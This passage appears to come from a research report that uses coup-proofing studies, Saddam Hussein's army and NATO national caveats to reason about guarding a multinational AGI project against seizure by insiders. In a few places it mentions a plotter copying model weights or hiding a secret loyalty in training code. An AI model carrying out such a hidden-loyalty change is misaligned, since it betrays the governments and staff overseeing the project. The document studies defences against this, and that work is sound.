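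Quinlivan chose three regimes that had survived, so his article cannot show how often these methods fail. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, argues that these methods end cycles of coups and keep rulers in power longer, but that the risk of a coup stays high throughout the extra years. But neither Saddam nor the Asads lost power in a coup. An American invasion removed Saddam in 2003, and rebels drove out Asad's son in 2024.

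### Why soldiers join a coup they dislike

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* helps explain what a rival force changes by describing how soldiers wait to see who is winning. Singh drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person does best by doing what he expects the others to do. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous, so announcing victory on the radio can bring that victory about. A review in War on the Rocks adds that senior generals succeed more often than junior officers because they have more connections and influence.

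In a simple model with invented numbers, an officer loses 10 points if he ends up on the losing side and nothing if he ends up on the winning side. He thinks the coup will succeed with probability q. His expected loss is 10(1 − q) if he joins the coup and 10q if he defends the president, so he does better by joining whenever q is above 0.5. His opinion of the president doesn't affect this choice, because one officer can't change the result and will have to live with it either way.

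### What happens to rulers who counterbalance

Erica De Bruin's book *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) is the most thorough study of counterbalancing. She used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources to describe the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years (De Bruin 2021, *6+1 Questions*). She recorded each force's supervisors, members, equipment and location, which let her identify those that could act as counterweights because they were outside military command and able to oppose the army. She included rulers who counterbalanced and fell, while many earlier studies had looked mainly at those who stayed in power.

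De Bruin found that coups succeed less often against rulers who counterbalance the army with rival security forces. She also found that an army's strength is only weakly correlated with counterbalancing and with coup success, so it probably doesn't explain the result. But rulers who counterbalance don't face fewer coup attempts. Her earlier article, *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018), reports that creating a new security force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year.

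The increase depends on the kind of force, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*. De Bruin also compared four rulers who created new forces in the 1960s and early 1970s.

| New force | Risk of a coup attempt in the following year | Ruler who created one |
|---|---|---|
| Popular militia | Higher | Modibo Keita in Mali, whom the army overthrew in 1968 |
| Intelligence service | Higher | None of the four |
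| Presidential guard | No significant change | Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana, whom the army overthrew in 1966 |
| Militarised police | No significant change | Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba, who both stayed in power |

De Bruin thinks that new forces provoke coups because soldiers resent them, but she acknowledges that her data can't rule out the possibility that rulers create new forces when they already expect a coup. A reviewer for the peace research institute PRIO would have liked to see whether her result on coup success holds under other measures of counterbalancing.

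A ruler who creates a new force may therefore be in more danger at first and safer later. The yearly chance of losing power in a coup is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. Nearly half of all attempts succeed, so a ruler with a 4 per cent yearly chance of facing one has about a 2 per cent chance of falling. Suppose a new guard cuts the success rate to one in three but doubles the chance of an attempt in its first year. The ruler's risk rises to 2.7 per cent that year and then drops to 1.3 per cent a year. Over the first two years, his total risk is about the same as it would have been without the guard, and after that it is lower. These figures are made up, but the first year is more dangerous whenever attempts rise by a larger factor than the success rate falls.

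### Resistance matters more than secrecy

A rival force could stop a coup in two ways. It could make the plot harder to arrange, since army commanders often meet without arousing suspicion, while the heads of separate forces rarely meet. Its members could also fight back, and they have good reason to, because the new rulers would see an armed group with ties to the old president as a threat and would probably disband it. The plotters can promise to leave the force alone, but nobody can hold them to that promise once they are in power.

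De Bruin examined 16 coup attempts, 12 failed and four successful, to find out whether resistance or the difficulty of coordinating mattered more. The targets included Panama's military ruler Manuel Noriega, the Kenyan president Daniel arap Moi and Morocco's King Hassan II. She found that resistance mattered much more.

Suppose that, in the model, a presidential guardsman will lose 6 points if he joins a coup that succeeds, because the new rulers will abolish his unit. His expected loss is now 6q + 10(1 − q) if he joins and still 10q if he resists, so he joins only if q is above 0.71. A radio broadcast that convinces everyone that the coup has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding will therefore win over the regular officers but not the guard.

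Foreign staff would probably protect an AI project in the same way, by refusing to help and raising the alarm. They would do less to stop a plot from forming, because a chief executive can leave foreign engineers out of her private meetings, and colleagues who share an office talk every day, unlike the commanders of an army and a palace guard.

An engineer's loss from refusing to help a plot that succeeds depends on her terms of employment. If she is on secondment and her government will take her back, she might lose only 2 points. If she helps and the plot fails, she loses 10, so she should refuse unless she thinks the plot has more than an 83 per cent chance of success. If she is an ordinary employee on a work visa, she could lose both her job and her home by refusing, say 15 points, and she should help once the chance passes 40 per cent. On these numbers, the employee on a visa would help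 at a lower chance of success than an American colleague with a threshold of 50 per cent.

An alarm would be useful even after a seizure had begun, because a coup leader needs everyone to believe that he has already won. If a seconded engineer tells her government what is happening, it can announce that the seizure is incomplete and that it will not recognise the new leadership, which gives undecided staff a reason to hold out. She would need a way to contact her government that the head of the project could not cut off.

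However, De Bruin found that a coup attempt is more likely to turn into a civil war when there is an armed counterweight. The Dominican Republic had a bloodless coup in 1963 and a coup in 1965 that led to civil war. If a foreign government's staff resisted an attempted seizure of an AI project, the result could be a confrontation between states. The host state might fear that enough to let the plotters keep what they had taken.

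### Foreign soldiers and ethnic armies

A presidential guard usually has the same nationality as the army it watches, so De Bruin's results don't show whether nationality itself matters. Armies that enlist foreigners provide closer evidence. In an article for War on the Rocks, Grasmeder counts more than 230 cases in the past two centuries. Some rulers enlist foreigners because they need more troops, others because they don't trust their own citizens with weapons. The Saudi monarchy, for example, has recruited Pakistanis as royal guards.

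Mehrl and Escribà-Folch (2023), in *The dictator’s legionnaires*, used Grasmeder's data to compare autocracies between 1946 and 2010. They counted a country as recruiting foreigners if it had an open policy that lasted at least six months and brought in at least 100 people. After they adjusted for wealth, population, military spending, armed conflict and how far the ruler dominated the state, the odds of a coup attempt were about half as high in years when a country had such a policy. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about a 7 per cent reduction to about a 72 per cent reduction.

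Idi Amin's Uganda shows how foreign recruits can protect a ruler. After taking power in 1971, Amin pushed several ethnic groups out of the army and brought in men from Sudan and Zaire. In 1974 Ugandan officers rebelled and initially captured Kampala. Amin's personal guard, under a commander from Zaire, and a marine regiment under a Sudanese commander were crucial in defeating them. These men had no following in Uganda and owed their positions to Amin, so they had little to gain from a new government.

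The same dependence makes foreign soldiers dangerous to everyone else. Mehrl and Escribà-Folch argue that foreigners are more willing than citizens to fire on crowds, and in Bahrain in 2011 recruits from Pakistan, Yemen and Jordan led the crackdown on protesters. Foreign employees whose jobs and visas depend on a lab's chief executive are in a similar position. They might help her against rebellious managers but would find it hard to resist her.

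Escribà-Folch, Faulkner and Mehrl (2025), in *Foreign Legionnaires and Military Mutinies*, point out that foreign recruits answer only to the state whose army they join. Their data exclude seconded officers, who still belong to their own country's forces. The statistics are therefore evidence about foreigners whom a national lab hires directly, not about staff on loan from another government.

Many rulers have recruited by ethnicity instead of nationality. Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire filled his officer corps with men from his home region, who made up almost 80 per cent of it by the end of his three decades in power, according to ADF Magazine. Other attempts went badly, as in Syria, where two generals from the Alawite religious minority took power in 1966 with the help of officers from the Druze and Isma'ili minorities. When a leading Druze officer failed to win a place in the new elite, Druze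 officers attempted another coup. It failed, and they lost their influence in the army as a result.

*The ethnic army and the state* (Harkness, 2016) notes that the first statistical studies found no consistent link between ethnicity and coups. In *When Soldiers Rebel*, Harkness argues that African soldiers rebelled along ethnic lines when a ruler was building or dismantling a system of ethnic privilege. Those who faced exclusion or the loss of old advantages attempted coups before they lost access to the army's weapons and other resources.

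### The dangerous months before a check takes effect

Foreign recruitment can cause the same kind of resentment. Escribà-Folch and colleagues studied mutinies worldwide from 1948 to 2015, counting revolts in which soldiers sought concessions rather than power. The odds of a mutiny were about 2.8 times as high in a year when a country began recruiting foreigners. Mutinies occurred in about 3 per cent of country-years, so the risk in such a year would be about 9 per cent, though the result rests on only 43 such years. Local soldiers feared for their pay, promotion and standing. Once foreigners were in place, though, they seem to have removed war as a cause of mutiny, perhaps by doing some of the dangerous work. Wars were associated with more mutinies only in countries without foreign recruits.

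In another article, summarised by Hamilton College, De Bruin argues that giving former rebels a share of power in a peace agreement can raise the risk of a coup, because the existing elite fears losing status. She cites coups in Burundi in 2001 and Guinea-Bissau in 1999.

*Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025), which appeared in print in July 2026, examines how dictators manage to divide their forces even though the army may retaliate. It treats timing as essential and focuses on the aftermath of failed coups. That would be a good time to act, since the most dangerous officers are often dead or in prison and the ruler has an excuse for drastic measures. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan purged Turkey's armed forces and civil service after the failed coup of 2016. Many former French colonies avoided some of the risk of retaliation because they inherited paramilitary forces at independence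 and could build on them.

The purpose of the new force may matter too. *Jumping on the Bandwagon* (Dworschak, 2020) studied security forces that joined uprisings against their governments. Dworschak argues that soldiers resent a ruler's attempt to weaken them, not the existence of several forces. India has many separate forces because fighting insurgents and deterring Pakistan require different skills, and it faces little risk of a coup. Dworschak found that forces divided by task were less likely to defect. This might explain why new militarised police caused less trouble than new militias in De Bruin's data, since police have ordinary work to do.

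An AI project would also face a dangerous period if a government turned an existing national lab into a multinational one. Suppose the lab's leaders learn in January that foreign key-holders will arrive in July. For six months they can still copy the weights with only their own staff's help, and they know that copying them will soon be much harder. The government could reduce the temptation by encrypting the weights and limiting outgoing data before it announces the change. Bringing in the key-holders while the models are too weak to be worth seizing would be safer still. A new joint project could have key-holders from its first day, when nobody has any privileges to lose. Dworschak's argument is a reason to give seconded staff real technical work, such as testing models or running part of the data centre, so that their colleagues don't see them only as guards.

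### Guards who answer to the ruler

Coup-proofing protects a ruler from his subordinates. An AI project needs similar protection from a department head or a group of engineers, but also from its own leader and the head of government. De Bruin's book is about traditional military coups in countries where norms against coups are weaker than in the United States. It doesn't cover self-coups, in which a leader already in office seizes more power. She wrote in 2021 that Donald Trump's efforts to remain in power had shown her the limits of studying these things separately.

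A counterweight can even make a self-coup easier. The second armies that Quinlivan describes reported directly to the ruler, and a ruler with three armed forces needs only one that will obey an illegal order. A chief executive might likewise set up a security team that reports to her alone and can reach every copy of the weights. The team would protect the project from rogue engineers, but it could also reduce the smallest group able to seize the project by colluding to two people, the chief executive and the head of the team.

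A rival group can restrain a leader only if it answers to somebody she can't dismiss and expects to lose if she succeeds in seizing power. Seconded staff meet the first condition if only their own government can replace them. The second depends on what that government expects from the plot. A presidential guard resists a coup partly because it can't trust the plotters' promises. But a chief executive who wanted a foreign government's help could give it a copy of the weights in advance, and a government with enough computing power to run them would not need to trust her.

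## What coup-proofing cost the Iraqi army, 1980 to 1988

Officers have to trust one another, talk privately and get several units to act together, whether they are planning a coup or fighting a war. Coup-proofing that protects a ruler from his army can therefore leave it less able to defend the country. A project that splits control of AI between governments may similarly slow its own research.

*Explaining Military Effectiveness* (Talmadge, 2011) examines how coup-proofing weakened the Iraqi army in the war with Iran from 1980 to 1988. Saddam Hussein kept tight political control of the whole army for about six years, then relaxed it for selected units. Those units had the same ruler and enemy as before and fought over some of the same ground, so the looser control probably contributed to any change in how they fought.

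### Four ways to keep officers weak

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980 with far more usable tanks and aircraft than Iran had. By mid-1982 Iran had regained most of its lost territory, and Iraq spent most of the next five years on the defensive. Saddam had come to power through coups, and one of his generals remembered him comparing the army to "a pet tiger". Talmadge groups Saddam's methods of controlling the army under promotion, training, command and information.

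Saddam promoted officers for loyalty, preferring members of the ruling Ba'th party and men from his home region. He promoted some lieutenant colonels to major general and gave them command of divisions, though they had never held the posts in between. Party members also led the Popular Army, a militia of 250,000. In February 1986 its soldiers were guarding the Faw peninsula, Iraq's outlet to the Gulf, when the Iranians landed in a rainstorm. Most of the militia fled within two days and left behind equipment that the Iranians used against other Iraqi units.

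Popular Army soldiers usually got about two months' training, mainly with small arms. Saddam sent very few regular officers abroad to train on their new weapons, because he feared they would come back from the Soviet Union with communist ideas. In 1980 Iraqi tank crews could not fire on the move and often missed when their tanks were stationary. The invading troops had not trained for street fighting, so when they reached the Iranian city of Khorramshahr, commanders had to put two brigades through an improvised course. The battle lasted about four weeks, and Iraq suffered 8,000 casualties against defenders who had little more than rifles, grenades and petrol bombs.

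Saddam and a small circle in Baghdad made almost all battlefield decisions. He also moved officers around so they could not build a following. In 1986 General Adin Tawfiq was holding the Iranian town of Mehran. Saddam had refused to let him occupy the heights around it, because that would have taken elite troops needed to defend Baghdad. When the Iranians attacked from those heights, Tawfiq asked for air support. The request had to go through Baghdad, and approval arrived after his troops had retreated. Saddam recalled Tawfiq and apparently had him executed.

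Saddam kept the army and air force apart so that they could not plan a coup together. During a battle in the marshes in 1984, the Iranians built a floating bridge 17 kilometres long, and Iraqi aircraft did nothing to stop them. Officers knew that intelligence staff listened to their conversations, and they hid bad news because reporting a failure could get them shot. Commanders at Faw may have concealed their first losses for this reason, while leaders in Baghdad still expected the main attack elsewhere.

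Iraqi engineers and supply troops did well throughout the war. In 1980 an entire armoured division crossed the Karun River in darkness. Talmadge suggests that Saddam had less to fear from men who could build bridges and deliver fuel than from men who could manoeuvre tanks or coordinate air strikes. If she is right, the army was weakest in the skills Saddam had deliberately restricted, which is better evidence that his controls caused the weakness than uniformly poor performance would have been.

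### What changed from 1986

After the defeats at Faw and Mehran, Saddam's generals demanded more independence. Between the middle of 1986 and the spring of 1987, he gave much of that independence to the Republican Guard, which he was expanding. He moved the army's best officers into the Guard and removed incompetent friends and relatives. The Guard rehearsed attacks on full-size copies of Iranian positions, and some firing ranges ran 24 hours a day. The training was so hard that many officers no longer wanted to serve in the Guard. Saddam also withdrew many of the political officers who supervised commanders, stopped rotating the commanders, and let them talk to the other services.

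In April 1988 the Guard led an attack to retake Faw. Artillery and more than 300 air sorties supported the ground troops, and units advancing from the north and south met as planned. They recaptured the peninsula within 35 hours and lost about 1,000 men. In 1986 Iraq had counterattacked there for weeks without success and suffered 8,000 to 10,000 casualties in the battle. Iraq won four more victories by July 1988, and the war ended in August.

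The new rules were one of several differences in 1988. Iraq attacked Faw that year with about 100,000 men against no more than 15,000, used nerve gas, and faced a country that was running out of volunteers. Kenneth Pollack, a military analyst whom Talmadge often cites, calls the improvement modest and says the attacks followed a rigid script. Talmadge replies that Iraq already had about five times as many tanks as Iran in 1984 and six times as many in 1986, and couldn't make good use of them. This is a good answer about weapons, but it doesn't address Iranian morale, which collapsed only in 1988. The Guard would also probably have improved somewhat even under the old rules, because Iraq had transferred its best officers there. And because Saddam changed all four practices at about the same time, nobody can say how much each had harmed the army.

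Saddam kept the controls that mattered most for his safety. The Guard, the Popular Army and the regular army still had separate chains of command. Talmadge also dates the Special Republican Guard to these years, whereas Quinlivan places it after the Gulf War. On Talmadge's account, Saddam let his best officers train, talk and make decisions together, but kept other armed men between them and the palace. These officers fought much better and did not overthrow him.

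The war may have made the reforms less risky. *When War Helps Civil–military Relations* (Talmadge and Piplani, 2016) found that the risk of a coup falls during long wars between states. *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (Talmadge, 2013) attributes the reforms to a change in what Saddam feared most. After the war he dismissed much of the Guard's leadership, and his army was ineffective again in 1991 and 2003.

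### Evidence from other armies

In *The Dictator's Army*, Talmadge compares Iraq and Iran with North and South Vietnam. South Vietnam's leaders spared the army's 1st Division the worst of these practices, and it fought about as well as the North Vietnamese, while most of the army fought badly.

Pilster and Böhmelt looked for the same effect statistically in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99* (2011). They found that the more an attacker had coup-proofed its army relative to its opponent, the more soldiers it lost for each defender killed. A comparison between countries can't easily show whether coup-proofing caused the losses, because rulers who fear coups often govern poor or divided countries, whose armies might fight badly anyway.

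A weaker army doesn't always leave a ruler exposed. *Recouping after Coup-Proofing* argues that coup-proofed states get much less from additional military spending, and that their leaders compensate with alliances or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Sudduth's (2016) review of this research, *Coup-proofing and civil war*, reports that global data from 1970 to 2001 support the argument. Powell (2017) studied authoritarian regimes between 1971 and 2011 and found that heavily coup-proofed regimes had a considerably higher risk of civil war when the risk of a coup was also high, but not when it was low. Powell attributes this to nervous rulers hesitating to send their guard units out to fight, although these units are often well armed and trained.

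Dividing an army may not weaken it if the government has a practical reason for the division. Dworschak expects specialised forces to fight better as well as to be more loyal, because they get suitable training and equipment. Tunisia under President Habib Bourguiba is one of his examples. The army's three parallel brigades were well funded and exercised together, while the Interior Ministry kept its own forces for dealing with unrest. The army resented having to help put down uprisings in 1978 and 1984, but it obeyed. Dworschak relies on an earlier study of his own for the effect on fighting.

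Iran had trouble because it gave two separately commanded forces the same task. Near Bostan in late 1981, the Revolutionary Guards attacked without waiting for the regular army's artillery. In later battles, their infantry repeatedly broke through Iraqi lines without tank support because the regular army had most of the tanks. Iraq's Republican Guard and regular army also had separate chains of command in 1988, but by then their commanders could talk to each other.

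### The same practices in an AI project

Governments sharing an AGI project might adopt versions of all four practices without meaning to weaken the project. They would have understandable reasons for each practice, such as fairness between members or fear that another country's staff would steal their secrets.

| Practice in Iraq | Counterpart in a joint AGI project | Probable cost |
|---|---|---|
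| Promotion by loyalty | Governments share out posts by nationality | Fewer candidates for each post |
| Restricted training | Compartments keep national teams from learning one another's work | Teams can't combine their parts or take over from one another |
| Centralised command | Several governments approve routine experiments | Researchers wait for answers |
| Restricted communication | Rules limit contact between researchers | Teams repeat work and hear about failures late |

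Sharing out posts by nationality does more harm in some posts than in others. Suppose 20 people could do a job and their ability follows a bell curve. On average, the best of them would be about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. If the job had to go to a country with only four of the 20, its best candidate would be about 1.0 above. That difference would be a serious loss if the job were head of research. A key-holder, though, mainly has to be careful and hard to intimidate, and many people are. Members could therefore reserve the key-holding posts by nationality and fill the research posts on merit.

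Limits on contact would probably harm security as well as research. They would barely hinder plotters at the top but would make it harder for everyone else to notice a plot. For example, the Japanese team couldn't find a secret loyalty in the American team's training code if it wasn't allowed to read that code.

### Checks on rare acts and on daily work

Seizing an AI project depends on a few acts that are hard to undo, mainly copying the weights and changing whom a model obeys. Researchers spend most of their time on other things, so a project can guard these acts closely without restricting daily work.

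Suppose a project has 500 researchers who each work 220 eight-hour days a year, or 880,000 hours in total. Each researcher starts one experiment a day, and one representative from each of three governments must approve it. If every request takes up an hour of the researcher's useful time and five minutes of each representative's, the project loses 137,500 hours a year. The researchers lose 110,000 of those hours, an eighth of their working time.

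Now suppose that the governments require approval only for copying weights and changing whom a model obeys, and that they get 50 such requests a year. Six reviewers spend two full days on each request while a team of ten waits. Each request then takes 256 hours of staff time, about 200 times as much as a request to run an experiment, but the yearly total is only 12,800 hours. The researchers lose 8,000 of these hours, less than 1 per cent of their time. The figures are invented, but even five times as many requests would take less than half the time needed to approve every experiment.

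Iraq's experience fits this arithmetic, since the Guard fought well in 1988 under a ruler who had kept his main defences against a coup. But those defences also kept elite troops back to protect Baghdad when Tawfiq needed them at Mehran.

Mehran also shows that a check on a rare act can do serious harm if the act is urgent. Tawfiq needed a quick answer about aircraft on one day, not a general right to command them. An AI project seldom has to copy its weights within the hour, but it may have to shut down a misbehaving model or cut off an intruder within minutes. Any one team should be able to do either without permission, because both are easy to reverse and neither gives anyone control of the model.

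The line between rare and daily acts is less clear in training. Researchers may adjust a model's behaviour many times a week, and a plotter could hide a change in the model's loyalty in a routine adjustment. If several governments had to approve every training run, the project would face the same problems as in the first example. They could instead let teams train experimental versions freely and examine a model only before it goes into wide use or gets access to important systems. A few insiders could still misuse an unexamined experimental version, but limiting how much computing power it may use would reduce that risk without making anyone wait for approval.

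### How a costly check can make seizure easier

If progress depends on researchers' hours, the project that approves every experiment would need more than 27 months to do what a rival without such checks does in 24. The project that checks only rare acts would finish about a week after the rival. A three-month delay could let a national project build AGI first, and the multinational project's foreign key-holders would have no say over the rival's weights. The members could make up some of the lost time by pooling their money and computing power, much as coup-proofed states turn to allies. But if the Iraqi pattern holds, extra computing power won't help much when the people using it can't work together.

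Pressure from a rival would also make the checks harder to keep. Saddam kept his restrictions through years of stalemate and relaxed them when he came to fear Iran more than his own officers, but he kept the ones that protected him. The head of an AI project has an incentive to drop the checks on copying weights and changing a model's loyalty, because they protect other people from her. If daily approvals are holding up research, she can ask the members to suspend the whole system until the emergency is over, and many honest researchers will support her. The members could refuse more easily if the checks on these rare acts were in a separate agreement, because they could then drop the daily approvals and leave those checks in place.

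## NATO crews and contingents when their governments disagree

The members of a joint AI project could sign an agreement on who may copy the weights. The agreement would protect them only if other governments refused to cooperate with a member that broke it, and if their refusal stopped the work. NATO members have often kept their soldiers out of operations their allies wanted. Some of these refusals stopped the operation, and others barely affected it.

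### Whose orders lent soldiers obey

A government that sends troops to a NATO operation puts them under a multinational commander but keeps the final say over what they do. According to *NATO at War* (2014), the opening chapter of a book by the political scientists David Auerswald and Stephen Saideman, governments use this authority to set national caveats, which are limits on what their troops may do. A caveat may confine troops to one region or forbid them to attack. Each contingent also has a "red card" holder, usually its most senior officer, who can refuse an order that nobody foresaw.

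The British general Mike Jackson used his red card in Kosovo in June 1999. Russian troops had moved to control Pristina airport, and the American general Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, ordered British troops to block the runways. Jackson replied, "I'm not going to start the Third World War for you." Clark appealed to the head of Britain's armed forces without success. Jackson could defy a superior officer because his government supported him. A seconded engineer's protection would likewise depend on whether her government agreed with her.

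A multinational commander may not control even the soldiers of his own country. Saideman and Auerswald's *Comparing Caveats* gives the example of Rick Hillier, a Canadian general who led NATO's force in Afghanistan in 2004. The Canadian troops there answered to a Canadian colonel with strict instructions, and Hillier had to call Ottawa to overrule the colonel. He often used other countries' soldiers instead. Staff on a joint AI project might likewise refuse orders from a project head of their own nationality, but she could give the work to another country's staff if they were willing to do it.

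### German crews in court

NATO's AWACS planes are converted Boeing 707s that carry a large radar and are used to direct fighter aircraft. The alliance owns them, which is unusual, and they fly with mixed crews. In *AWACS-Einsatz ohne Parlamentsbeschluss?*, the German military lawyer Dreist (2004) counted 30 crews of 17 people from eleven nations. Four people fly the plane, and the other 13 include fighter controllers, radar operators and technicians. About a third of the crew members were German.

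In April 1993 NATO was about to enforce a ban on flights over Bosnia. The Free Democrats, the junior party in Germany's governing coalition, asked the Federal Constitutional Court to keep Germans off the planes. The Los Angeles Times' *Bonn Dispute Grows Over Role in Bosnia* (1993) described the government as in effect suing itself. *Court decision on no-fly zone relieves Bonn* (Crawshaw and Marshall, 1993) reports that NATO's secretary general, Manfred Wörner, told the judges that the German crews were "decisive" and that "things would go badly" without them. The court let them fly, mainly because withdrawing them would have damaged Germany's foreign relations.

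In its full ruling of July 1994, the Federal Constitutional Court (1994) allowed German forces to join such operations but required the government to get approval from the Bundestag, the German parliament, for each armed deployment, generally in advance. The government did not ask for approval in February 2003, when NATO sent AWACS planes to watch Turkey's airspace before the American invasion of Iraq. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder called the flights routine, but the Free Democrats, by then in opposition, went back to court. The government argued that the planes could not do their job if so many Germans left. The Federal Constitutional Court (2003) refused to order a withdrawal, partly because withdrawing the Germans would weaken the unit.

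Germans took part in all 105 flights, which ended in April 2003. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 7 May 2008* (2008) found only five years later that the government should have asked the Bundestag for approval.

Having many staff in a joint unit both strengthens and weakens a government's power to refuse. Withdrawing them would do more damage, which also makes judges and ministers hesitate to order it. A member government whose engineers were hard to replace in an AI project would probably face the same pressure to leave them at work, especially if the evidence of a seizure was unclear.

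Schröder's government said several times that it would withdraw its crews if Turkey entered the war. Turkey did not enter, though nobody can tell whether the warning influenced that decision. Members of an AI project could similarly announce which acts they would treat as a seizure and that they would withdraw their staff in response. A plotter would then know the consequences beforehand, and the members' own ministers would have less to decide during a crisis.

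### Libya without the Germans

On 17 March 2011 the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya from Muammar Gaddafi's troops. Germany abstained. Five days later, as NATO prepared to enforce an arms embargo, Germany withdrew its 60 to 70 AWACS crew members from the Mediterranean, according to Hallam's *German AWACS answer* (2011) and SAnews' *Germany withdraws from NATO operations* (2011). It also took back command of two frigates and two other ships.

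The planes flew without them, making nearly 250 flights and spending more than 2,100 hours in the air between the end of March and the end of October, according to the NATO E-3A Component's *Component receives pennant for Operation Unified Protector* (2014). The crews on board directed all the NATO aircraft over Libya. Those aircraft flew more than 26,500 missions, according to NATO's *Last Air Mission of Unified Protector concluded* (2011).

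Wörner's warning did not come true in Libya partly because the operation needed few of the unit's crews. The planes made little more than one flight a day, each lasting about eight and a half hours. Five crews could have covered that even if each flew only every fourth day. If the unit still had about 30 crews, as in 2004, losing every German would have left enough people for 20, provided that the nationalities were spread evenly across the jobs. Air & Space Forces Magazine also shows an American AWACS plane returning from the operation, and *RAF Sentry helps control operations over Libya* describes Britain's use of its own.

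Germany itself helped to fill the gap. NATO had begun AWACS flights over Afghanistan in January 2011 without German crews. In *Speech by Foreign Minister Guido Westerwelle to the German Bundestag* (2011), Westerwelle recalled that NATO's experts had said they could manage without Germans, but argued that Libya had changed the situation. According to Stars and Stripes' *Germany to increase role in Afghanistan, stay out of Libya* (2011), the Bundestag voted 407 to 113 on 25 March to send up to 300 soldiers for the Afghan flights, which freed other crews for Libya.

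Germany refused to take part in the operation but did not try to stop it. NATO decides by consensus, so Germany could have withheld its agreement when the alliance took command. It could also have made the AWACS planes' work very difficult, because their main base is at Geilenkirchen, in western Germany. The case shows that an operation can survive the loss of one country's staff, but not what would have happened if Germany had used all its powers.

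The fleet still works in much the same way. NATO's *AWACS*, updated in July 2026, lists 14 planes with personnel from 19 countries. Since September 2025, the planes have supported Eastern Sentry, a NATO operation on the alliance's eastern flank. The allies have also set limits that apply to a whole mission. When the planes helped the coalition fighting Islamic State from 2016 to 2022, they stayed out of Iraqi and Syrian airspace and did not coordinate air strikes.

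### Caveats in Afghanistan

NATO's commanders in Afghanistan had to contend with 50 to 80 known caveats, and others that governments had not disclosed. Saideman and Auerswald interviewed about 85 officials and officers to find out where the caveats came from. They compared the 16 countries that had more than 500 soldiers in Afghanistan in December 2009.

| Caveats | Coalition governments | Other governments |
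|---|---|---|
| Tight | Belgium, Germany, Italy, Turkey | Romania, Spain |
| Medium | Netherlands, Norway, Sweden | Australia |
| Medium, then loose | None | Canada, France |
| Loose | Denmark | Poland, United Kingdom, United States |

The proposed explanation is that the more reluctant parties in a governing coalition agree to send troops only on certain conditions, which then last because several parties must agree to change them. The pattern is fairly clear but is based on few countries, and Turkey is a doubtful example because a single party has governed it since 2002.

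Where one person decides, the caveats depend more on that person's experience. Ray Henault, who headed Canada's armed forces until 2005, remembered the scandal after Canadian soldiers beat a prisoner to death in Somalia and kept his officers under close control. Hillier, his successor, had found such limits maddening in the Balkans and Afghanistan, and let commanders act first and explain later. French policy changed in a similar way when Nicolas Sarkozy became president in 2007. His predecessor had kept most regular troops in relatively safe Kabul, and Sarkozy moved them to more dangerous areas.

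These findings suggest that some governments would be harder than others to draw into a seizure. A plotter might need only the president in one country but the leaders of two or three parties in another, so a coalition government may add several people to the smallest group that would have to collude. But a single minister can sometimes relax the rules without announcing it. In 2009 the German defence minister, Franz Josef Jung, lifted some of the limits on attacking and on heavy weapons, and members of the Bundestag's defence committee were surprised to learn of it that July.

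The caveats put allied soldiers in danger. In spring 2006 rioters in the northern city of Meymana attacked a Norwegian base, and the Norwegians were outgunned. German troops were the largest force nearby, but their caveats barred them from leaving their own area. British soldiers eventually came to help, and *NATO at War* quotes a senior American general as saying "it was a near thing". German trainers also had to stay behind when the Afghan battalions they were training went to fight outside the north. Canadian commanders in Kabul in early 2004 sometimes waited 24 hours or more for an answer from Ottawa.

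The war continued despite the caveats. Together with troop limits and equipment shortages, they led the United States to nearly double its own force in 2009. As NATO's largest member, it had enough soldiers to make up for what its allies would not do, and the largest member of an AI project might be able to do the same with engineers.

### Belgium leaves Rwanda

Belgium's withdrawal from the UN force in Rwanda in April 1994 did far more damage. The force was helping to carry out a peace agreement and had 2,165 troops and 321 military observers, according to the United Nations' *Rwanda* (1996). On 6 April President Juvénal Habyarimana died when his plane came down, and the genocide of the Tutsi minority began. Ten Belgian paratroopers were killed while trying to protect the prime minister.

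Belgium then decided to withdraw its 440 soldiers, a fifth of the troops. This was a smaller share than the Germans had in the AWACS crews. But the UN secretary-general, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, told the Security Council that the force's task would become "untenable" unless Belgium changed its mind or an equally well-equipped contingent took over, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Considers Withdrawal of Force in Rwanda* (1994) reported.

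The UN had soldiers to replace the Belgians but not the equipment. About 800 Ghanaians were to take over the airport in Kigali, the capital, while the Belgians took most of their heavy equipment home, according to Reuters' *Belgian troops trickle home after Rwanda mission* (1994). When the Security Council later decided to rebuild the force, Ghana offered to send troops at once, but at the end of May its troops were still waiting for other countries to supply armoured vehicles. The UN expected the first stage of the new deployment to take another four to six weeks.

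By 20 April the force was down to 1,515 troops and 190 observers. The next day the Security Council voted to cut it to about 270 people, but 444 were still in Rwanda in mid-May. By some estimates, 200,000 people had been killed by the end of April.

The Belgian withdrawal was one of several causes of the collapse. The peace agreement had already broken down, other soldiers also left, and the Security Council chose to shrink the force instead of reinforcing it. Belgium contributed to that choice by campaigning for all the other troops to leave, according to the Peace Accords Matrix's *Withdrawal of Troops*.

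### Four tests of a refusal

A refusal stops an operation when too few people remain for some task that the operation can't do without. Suppose that n people can do the task, d of them leave, r replacements arrive in time, and the task needs m people. The operation can continue only if

n − d + r ≥ m

for every essential task. A surplus of people in one job doesn't make up for a shortage in another, unless they can switch jobs.

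Each AWACS crew in Dreist's account had one radar technician, so 30 crews had 30 technicians. If ten of them were German and left, the other 20 could easily have covered Libya. But if all 30 had been German, their departure would have left no plane able to fly with its usual crew, even though only one crew member in 17 would have gone. The same would be true of equipment if one country supplied all the armoured vehicles or encryption keys that an operation needed.

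Whether a refusal will have much effect depends on what share of the staff leave, whether they have skills that nobody else has, whether their government can take or lock up essential equipment, and how long it takes to replace the people who left.

| Test | Germany and the AWACS planes, 2011 | Belgium and the UN force, 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of staff | About a third of crew members | A fifth of the troops |
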